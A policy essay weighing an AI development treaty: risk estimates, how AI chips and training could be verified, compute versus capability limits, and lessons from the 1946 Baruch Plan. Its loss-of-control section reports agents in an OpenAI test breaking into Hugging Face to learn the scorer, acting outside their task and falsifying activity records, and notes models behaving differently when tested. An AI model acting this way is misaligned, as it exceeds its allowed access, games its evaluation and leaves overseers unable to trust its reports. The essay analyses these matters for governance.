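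Even successful attacks on infrastructure could fall far short of a global catastrophe. The NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but probably not to change their goals much (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Killing millions of people would require someone who wanted to do it and a weapon capable of it, such as an engineered virus.

The case that AI will supply such a weapon still rests mostly on forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed its panel in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in infrastructure systems or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. So far, the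 evidence on misuse supports the preparations Helen Toner recommends more clearly than it supports a halt to AI development.

### Loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped an OpenAI hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

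Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together on ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents used the attack mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Agents took part even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

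In its August report, OpenAI described the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the main model was a prototype that it did not plan to release, so a repeat in a public product is less likely. OpenAI's response is less reassuring, because in late June staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test but saw no need to stop it. They noticed signs of the July attack six days after it had ended.

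The METR investigation had limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse the records. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report.

People who fear losing control of AI have long argued that it could be dangerous without a sinister goal, because access and resources help with almost any goal. The incident fits that argument, since the agents broke into a company for a test score, but breaking into one company is far easier than overpowering humanity.

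Today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summarises. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

Rendall and colleagues explain why developers might not notice a problem in time. Training rewards a model for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so good behaviour in training does not reveal which goal the model has learned. Frontier models can also often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to believe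 that there is no risk, but they do not show how large it is.

### Whether AI would improve itself quickly

Losing control of AI is more likely if its abilities grow faster than researchers can learn to manage them. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that predictions of explosive self-improvement rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not adequately supported. Good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures. Research can also stall at a step that nobody has sped up, such as building chips.

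How fast AI improves depends heavily on whether each doubling of its research ability takes less or more time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years if each took 20% less time than the last because better AI speeds up the work, but about 26 years if each took 20% longer because the problems get harder.

Rendall and colleagues consider Thorstad's paper possibly one of the two strongest against the idea, but they think a feedback loop may already have begun because AI engineering now depends so heavily on coding agents. Better AI also attracts investment and could help design and manufacture chips, which might remove some of the bottlenecks. This reply is reasonable, but coding is one of the easier parts of research to automate, and the slower parts could still limit overall progress.

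If Thorstad's argument is right, AI could still reach dangerous levels slowly. The main difference is that governments would have longer to see it coming and negotiate.

### War between states

Nuclear arsenals already exist, and rivalry over AI could make governments more likely to fight, as discussed earlier. How much AI would add to the danger of nuclear war remains uncertain.

Rendall and colleagues worry that states will let AI make or shape decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge, but a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive. Researchers have repeatedly shown that adversaries can manipulate frontier models with carefully chosen inputs. It is uncertain whether leaders would trust such a model in a real crisis. AI might also help leaders by correcting their misjudgements about the other side or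 by monitoring arms control agreements.

A treaty could reduce this danger by easing the rivalry, but it could also increase the danger. The MIRI draft would permit military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort, so a dispute over compliance could start a war.

### What experts estimate

In the best-known survey, conducted in 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

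Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, says the invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence against a large bias of that kind, but it also means many answers came from people who had barely considered the question.

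The way a survey asks for a probability can greatly change the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. People who work with probabilities every day may be more consistent, but a 5% answer from anyone else could mean little more than "unlikely".

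Scher and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as part of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. They report that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows widespread concern, but the other 62% of respondents gave a figure below the 10% that Scher and colleagues use in their case against racing.

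Newer estimates cover different outcomes. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026).

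| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities: for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow AI progress | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2050 | Median 1% |
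| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | The same | By 2050 | Median 5% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

The highest figure in the table is for the mildest outcome. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, and damage on that scale has not led to proposals for a worldwide treaty. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is much closer to the catastrophe that treaty supporters have in mind. Its median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

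Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" (Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*), so his estimate depends on what he expects future systems to do. He can see unreleased models, which most survey respondents can't. But people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor. His view is somewhat stronger evidence because he had long expected gradual progress.

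Axios reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the risk at 10% to 20% but calls all such figures a "gut feeling". Their disagreement is good evidence that nobody can calculate the risk, but it gives little reason to think the risk is tiny.

### Comparison with the bomb in 1945

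Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, contrasts this with AI in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, noting that leading AI scientists have not calculated that the risk is negligible and say they know of no way to control systems more intelligent than people.

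The comparison also exposes a weakness in the case for an AI treaty. The Franck Report could rely on well-understood physics even before the first atomic test, and after Hiroshima anyone could see what the bomb did. For AI, there is no accepted theory that predicts when a system will escape control, and no system has caused comparable destruction.

But Hiroshima showed only that one bomb could destroy a city. Einstein's committee was extrapolating when it claimed that a nuclear war would surely destroy civilisation, and governments had to act on that claim without a demonstration. The survivors of a destroyed city can also warn everybody else, but if a superintelligence took control permanently, there might be nobody able to act on the lesson, so a government that insists on proof as clear as Hiroshima may get it too late.

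### Acting on a disputed probability

A government does not have to settle these disputes before it acts. It can weigh each possibility by how likely it seems. As an illustration, take a country of 100 million people whose government sees a 20% chance of rapid AI progress and an 80% chance of slow progress. With the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for 2050, the risk of catastrophe is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

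If the catastrophe killed a tenth of the population, or 10 million people, the expected loss would be 180,000 lives. If a treaty reduced the risk to 1% by keeping progress slow, the expected loss would fall by 80,000 lives. On this measure, the government should sign if it expects the treaty to cause fewer than 80,000 deaths, for instance by delaying new medicines.

A government that saw only a 2% chance of rapid progress would expect the treaty to save 8,000 lives, and might reasonably refuse to sign it. If the catastrophe killed everyone, both estimates of lives saved would be ten times as large. The government therefore has to judge how likely rapid progress is, how bad the catastrophe would be, and whether the treaty would work. The panel did not forecast the effects of a treaty, and the slow-progress world it considered might be safer or more dangerous than one in which governments held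 AI back by force.

Rendall and colleagues argue that it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if it probably isn't real. This argument is persuasive for measures that cost little and that governments can reverse, such as outside investigations of incidents. It is weaker for a ban lasting decades, because a treaty could also lead to unlikely but terrible outcomes, including war and permanent tyranny. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any policy if such risks are counted on only one side.

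### Findings that would move each side

Sceptics should worry more if agents kept themselves running outside a company's control for weeks, or if they hid their actions from human investigators as well as from an automatic scorer. It would count against Thorstad's argument if AI's research ability doubled in less and less time without a matching increase in chips and staff. Successful AI-assisted attacks on well-defended targets would be the warning sign for misuse.

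Treaty supporters would have less reason to worry if developers could trace misbehaviour to a particular part of training, remove it, and find that the fix still worked in much stronger models. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models involved in an incident, interview staff, and test how removing parts of the training data changes behaviour. The case for urgency would also weaken if AI wrote nearly all the code at leading companies for several years and progress did not speed up.

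## Can AI chips and training be monitored as uranium is?

A treaty can reduce the danger only if each government can tell whether the others are complying. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker reviewed the record of nuclear inspections and concluded that checking rules on large-scale AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements was, but only after substantial preparation. Governments would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an early inspection system that they could expand quickly. Baker was writing about AI that takes thousands of specialised chips to develop, so his conclusion would be weaker if developers came to need far fewer.

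### From lithography machines to data centres

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the EUV machines that commercial chip factories use. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the fast memory used with them. The finished chips go into data centres, which are much less concentrated.

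| AI stage | Who controls it | Nuclear stage | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One Dutch company | Uranium mining | Kazakhstan mines about 40%, with Canada and Namibia next |
| Advanced chip factories | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan | Enrichment | Four groups, based in Russia, western Europe and China, do nearly all commercial enrichment |
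| Large data centres | 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts (MW) | Reactors | About 440 power reactors in some 30 countries |

The data-centre figure is a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They were only 70% confident in it and thought it was probably too low. Companies have built many more data centres since.

The early stages of production are easier to monitor for AI chips than for uranium. Many countries have some uranium ore, whereas the EUV lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips have to be manufactured. Chip factories are a bottleneck, as enrichment plants are, and inspectors could count the chips they make. Inspectors would need access to mainland China as well as Taiwan, because Huawei's chips come from Chinese factories that use older lithography machines.

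Data centres are harder to monitor than reactors. An operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium from a power reactor usually has to change how they refuel it, which inspectors can notice. A data centre operator can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without changing anything visible in the building.

Training doesn't require one of the largest data centres, either. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used much less. At the speed that the MIRI draft assumes for an Nvidia H100, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 11,600 chips 100 days. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that 20,000 chips use about 30 MW, so 11,600 would use about 17 MW. Over two years, a developer would need only about 1,600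 chips and 2.4 MW. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips themselves because they expect secret data centres to be difficult to find. The register in the MIRI draft would do this by following each chip from the factory to a declared site. It resembles the IAEA's bookkeeping for uranium and needs no new science, but it would reveal how much computing power each company and army owns, which they normally keep private.

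Inspectors have to count chips very accurately. Chris McGuire expected Nvidia to make 6.75 million AI chips in 2026. If inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the 67,500 missing chips could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days, even if each were no faster than an H100. Missing chips also leave none of the physical traces that help inspectors find missing uranium.

New chips are easier to monitor than the millions that companies have already sold without anyone tracking them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the option of restraining AI if this untracked stock becomes too large. It recommends that they locate existing stockpiles now and limit direct chip purchases by small buyers, who could rent computing power over the internet instead. Most chips would then stay in a small number of large data centres. These measures would be useful even before a treaty,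 but they become less effective with each year that new chips go untracked.

### Satellites and electricity records

Governments already have satellites that can spot a large data centre under construction, with its cooling equipment and power lines. The pictures show almost nothing about how a company trains its models. But they have to be recent, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

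Chips in an ordinary building or underground are harder to see. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that sensors could pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, but describes this as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

Electricity records cover more places, since every cluster needs power. But small clusters can be hard to tell apart from hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses, which also use power steadily day and night. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a total power reading can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling either. The electricity company also has to cooperate, and a government hiding a project could order it not to.

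Satellites and electricity records work well for finding the largest sites, where the most advanced models are likely to be trained today. They are little use for enforcing the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit, because 16 chips use only about 24 kilowatts.

### Inspections and reports

Inspectors who can enter a building can count the chips and check the cables between them. They may also see a company's hardware designs and its customers' names, so a treaty would have to restrict what they could record.

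Surprise visits work better against a project with many sites than against one with a single site. Suppose a government has hidden a project at *k* of the places where it could be, and inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of all those places. The chance that they find at least one part of it is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site, inspectors must visit 95% of the possible locations if there is one such site, but only about 26% if there are ten. Splitting a project across several sites makes each one less conspicuous but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Electricity data can shorten the list of locations to visit. The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose freely where to go, but under the MIRI draft the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory.

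The most familiar way to monitor training is to require developers to report it. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify regulators about general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Anthropic's figures, the American requirement would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

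Inspectors need an independent way to check what developers report about their training runs. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat a small part of it to see whether one snapshot led to the next. This could show that a declared run had followed the rules, but the inspectors would need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

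*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both governments must trust. The records could reveal a false report about a known cluster, but they can't reveal an undeclared cluster.

Article VII of the MIRI draft would also allow inspectors to slow the connections between chips. Large-scale training normally requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. With slower connections, a company could keep its existing services running but would find it hard to train a big new model. This approach exposes few secrets because inspectors don't need to read any code. It would be less effective if researchers found good ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts that research.

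Restricting how people use finished models would require much wider monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was using AI for banned research. Treaty supporters increasingly need this kind of check because AI does a growing share of the work of developing AI.

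### Devices attached to chips and built into them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification so that inspectors don't depend on any one method. One layer uses features built into chips. Two use attached devices: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

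If three independent methods each missed 30% of violations, all three together would miss 2.7%. The benefit is smaller if the methods can fail for the same reason, as they might where one government controls the staff, the building and the power supply.

The power sensors have had the most informative tests. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power use of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings as the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models new to it. Training was easy to recognise partly because the chip updates the model's adjustable numbers at regular intervals.

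Even with a test that is 97% accurate, most alarms would be false if hidden training were rare. If one recording in 1,000 came from hidden training, and the test detected 97% of those but wrongly flagged 3% of the rest, only about 3% of its alarms would be real. A government that accused a rival after one alarm would usually be wrong, though inspectors could repeat the measurement or combine it with other evidence.

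*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that all three of its detection rules wrongly flagged five other kinds of work as training at least 97% of the time, because their power use had a similar rhythm. On one unusual kind of real training, one rule caught every case, while the other two caught 59% and 47%. A power signal can therefore justify a closer look, but it can't prove a violation.

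Inspectors might do better by checking an operator's specific claim about what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the current flowing into a chip fits the declared job. Nuclear inspectors have a similar method for checking a warhead against measurements of a trusted example. Inspectors could also use the performance readings that chips already produce, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests this approach against operators who try to deceive the software. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found no systematic tests of deliberate deception, so the research is moving quickly.

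Location checks are closer to everyday use. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which replies with a cryptographic key that identifies it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little because networks are often slow. The method reveals only a rough location, and chipmakers could add it to some existing chips through a software update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

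In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. *5G CATS* (2026) calls timed messages the state of the art for these checks, but notes that current schemes only report a chip's location and leave enforcement to others. The paper proposes a design that would let the hardware act when a chip is in the wrong place.

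Other built-in mechanisms are further from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototype of a counter that records how many operations a chip performs, although this would be the best mechanism for enforcing a FLOP limit. Built-in mechanisms might also require replacing chips that have poor security, whereas technicians could fit external sensors to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart add that any mechanism may be very hard to protect against attack by highly capable AI. Inspectors would therefore have to keep improving their equipment as AI improved.

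### Why a fixed limit loosens

The amount of compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas physics sets the amount of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb, which hardly changes. Finke argues that a fixed compute limit does not pause AI progress, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes *R* operations to train today, a treaty caps training at *C*, and better methods divide the requirement by *g* each year. After *t* years the requirement is *R* / *g*ᵗ. The cap stops binding when this falls to *C*, which happens after

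*t* = log(*R* / *C*) / log(*g*)

Take the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and assume, purely for illustration, that the dangerous capability now takes 10²⁶. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the cap stops binding after about 4.2 years. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Compute needed today | 1.9-fold yearly gain | Threefold yearly gain | Tenfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
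| 10 times the cap | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times the cap | 7.2 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 10.8 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure. The lowest figure comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), in which Patel and Han combined training methods and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

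The experiment behind Patel and Han's figure used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what frontier developers use. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. The figure may therefore be too low for frontier training. But a strict cap would keep developers at a scale where some of those innovations were less useful, so innovation might weaken the cap more slowly than the frontier trend suggests.

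The tenfold column illustrates what might happen if AI greatly accelerated AI research. The newest evidence on this is hard to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models for METR. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

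Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so that doesn't mean efficiency is improving seven times faster. gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rate should drop again once OpenAI has caught up. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The data make a sustained acceleration more plausible, but nine months of results from one company are not enough to base a treaty's limits on.

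Anthropic's disclosure may matter more for inspectors, because it directly concerns the amount of compute. backslashN argues that the disclosure is bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, including *Plan A*, which assumed that inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit new algorithms. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, and that the strongest probably took more. He roughly guessed that an early version of Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods discovered since would reduce that to 10²⁶. The lower figure is still 100 times the MIRI cap, so the cap has some margin today.

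Governments could lower the cap as methods improved. To keep the same capability out of reach at a threefold yearly gain, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² in about 4.2 years. The MIRI draft exempts training below 10²² from monitoring. If restricting research cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, the original cap in the example would last about 17.5 years instead of 4.2. But ideas are much harder to inspect than chips, and a single secret advance could shorten that period by several years.

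### Limiting compute or limiting capability

A limit on what a model can do would not loosen in the same way. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a shared measure of capability called perplexity. It is another way to express loss. For each token of a test text, a model assigns some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Then

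loss = average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test text falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know which ones. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone.

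Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These omissions leave it far short of treaty-level governance.

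Perplexity is an attractive measure because a better pretraining method lowers it even if the developer uses no more chips, and a compute cap misses that kind of progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it is a flawed basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the time before the limit was lifted to find better ways to train models.

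OpenAI's history supports him. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that its models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules based on the scale of pretraining could miss gains from models that reason for longer before answering. He also thought pretraining might be hitting a wall, which now looks wrong.

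Perplexity is also difficult to compare between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.50. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but developers would still need to agree on a test text that none of their models had been trained on.

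The biggest drawback of perplexity for a treaty between rivals is that inspectors can't observe it from outside. They would have to run the model or trust someone who had, and a government could show them a weaker model than its best. They can count chips before a training run starts, but can only forecast its final loss. Perplexity would probably work better as a guide for setting the compute cap. If tests showed that developers could reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the treaty's technical body could cut the cap to a third of its previous level. Reinforcement learning would still need a separate limit, like the MIRI draft's restriction on further training.

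### Tests in working data centres

Many of these methods have worked only on a single chip or in short trials. Governments could test them at full scale before negotiating a treaty. For example, the operator of a working data centre could secretly move some chips into storage and ask inspectors to find the discrepancy. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 32 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so an inspection that could detect only losses of 1,000 chips or more would be too crude to enforce it.

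For several months, the same site could run a mixture of ordinary work, hidden training and harmless work that resembles training. Inspectors would have to identify each without being told which was which, and the organisers would publish the inspectors' false alarms and misses. Meanwhile, the company's engineers could try to reconstruct its secrets from the inspectors' data. If they succeeded, Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to install the equipment, however accurate it was.

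Testing whether inspectors can find undeclared sites needs a separate exercise. A government could set up a cluster of AI chips without telling its own inspectors where it was, then see whether they found it from purchases, satellite images and electricity records. A failure would be especially informative because domestic inspectors would get far more cooperation from local companies than foreign inspectors could expect.

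Independent teams could also compete each year to reproduce a fixed level of capability with as little compute as possible. The results would show how fast the cap needed to fall and how small a cluster inspectors needed to detect. If the necessary compute fell tenfold in a year, inspectors who could reliably find a cluster of 1,000 chips would need to find one of 100 the next year.

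## Would rival governments sign such a treaty and stay in it?

Inspectors can count chips only in countries that let inspectors in. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic industry to an international authority if every other country accepted the same control, and the Soviet Union refused. The offer is the nearest precedent for an ambitious AI treaty, so it matters whether the Soviet Union would have accepted better terms.

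### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, led the committee that prepared the American position. He relied on a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the panel's ideas. Their report came out in March.

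The panel rejected a simple ban with inspections because countries would still own enrichment plants and compete to improve them. Inspectors would have to guess what each plant was for, and a government that changed its mind would already have everything it needed to make bombs.

The panel proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made significant amounts of plutonium, and own the enriched uranium and plutonium they produced. It would also do research on atomic explosives so that its staff could recognise violations. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine.

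If only the authority may enrich uranium, violations are much easier to recognise, because a national enrichment plant breaks the rules even if its owner says it is for generating electricity. The MIRI draft borrows this idea by treating any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence. The panel also wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries, so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing the plants on its own soil.

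### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom many senators trusted, to present the plan at the UN in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but was less keen on letting it own the mines. He added swift and certain punishment for countries that broke the atomic rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

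Acheson thought the change on vetoes would only put the Soviet Union off. If a great power broke the agreement, punishing it would mean war, and the other powers would decide whether to fight regardless of the voting rules.

The order of steps was as contentious as the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and admit foreign officials while the Americans still had their bombs. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to give up its bombs with little assurance that nobody else was building any.

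Moscow had other reasons to refuse. American allies would have outvoted it in the new authority, whose foreign staff would have run important industries inside a secretive planned economy. In August 1945 Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained American designs. The United States weakened its case by exploding two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

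Hatz summarises two studies that draw lessons for AI from this failure. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) attribute it to the developing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States. They also find it encouraging that governments, frightened by the bomb, spent a few years after the war seriously discussing proposals that would normally have looked naive. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND (2025) put more weight on fairness. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the RAND researchers expect a country behind in AI to reject any treaty that looks similar.

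Boudreaux and colleagues' warning applies to the MIRI draft, even though its limits are the same for everyone. The draft would let people keep using existing models but forbid training new ones above 10²⁴ FLOP. American companies would therefore keep private models that Chinese companies could no longer legally match. Negotiators could address this by giving both countries access to the same models or by retiring the strongest ones, but either concession would make it harder to win support for the treaty in Washington.

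MIRI takes the opposite approach to Baruch on vetoes. Its two-member council can act only if the United States and China agree, so neither would have to accept being outvoted. This weakens enforcement, though Acheson's argument suggests that the loss is smaller than it looks.

The Baruch Plan is weak evidence that governments would reject any AI treaty. Stalin might have refused any terms in 1946, since he had no bomb and badly wanted one. China today has nuclear weapons and AI models only months behind the best American ones, so it would negotiate from a much stronger position than Stalin did and have less reason to think that a treaty would leave it defenceless.

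### Limits between unequal powers

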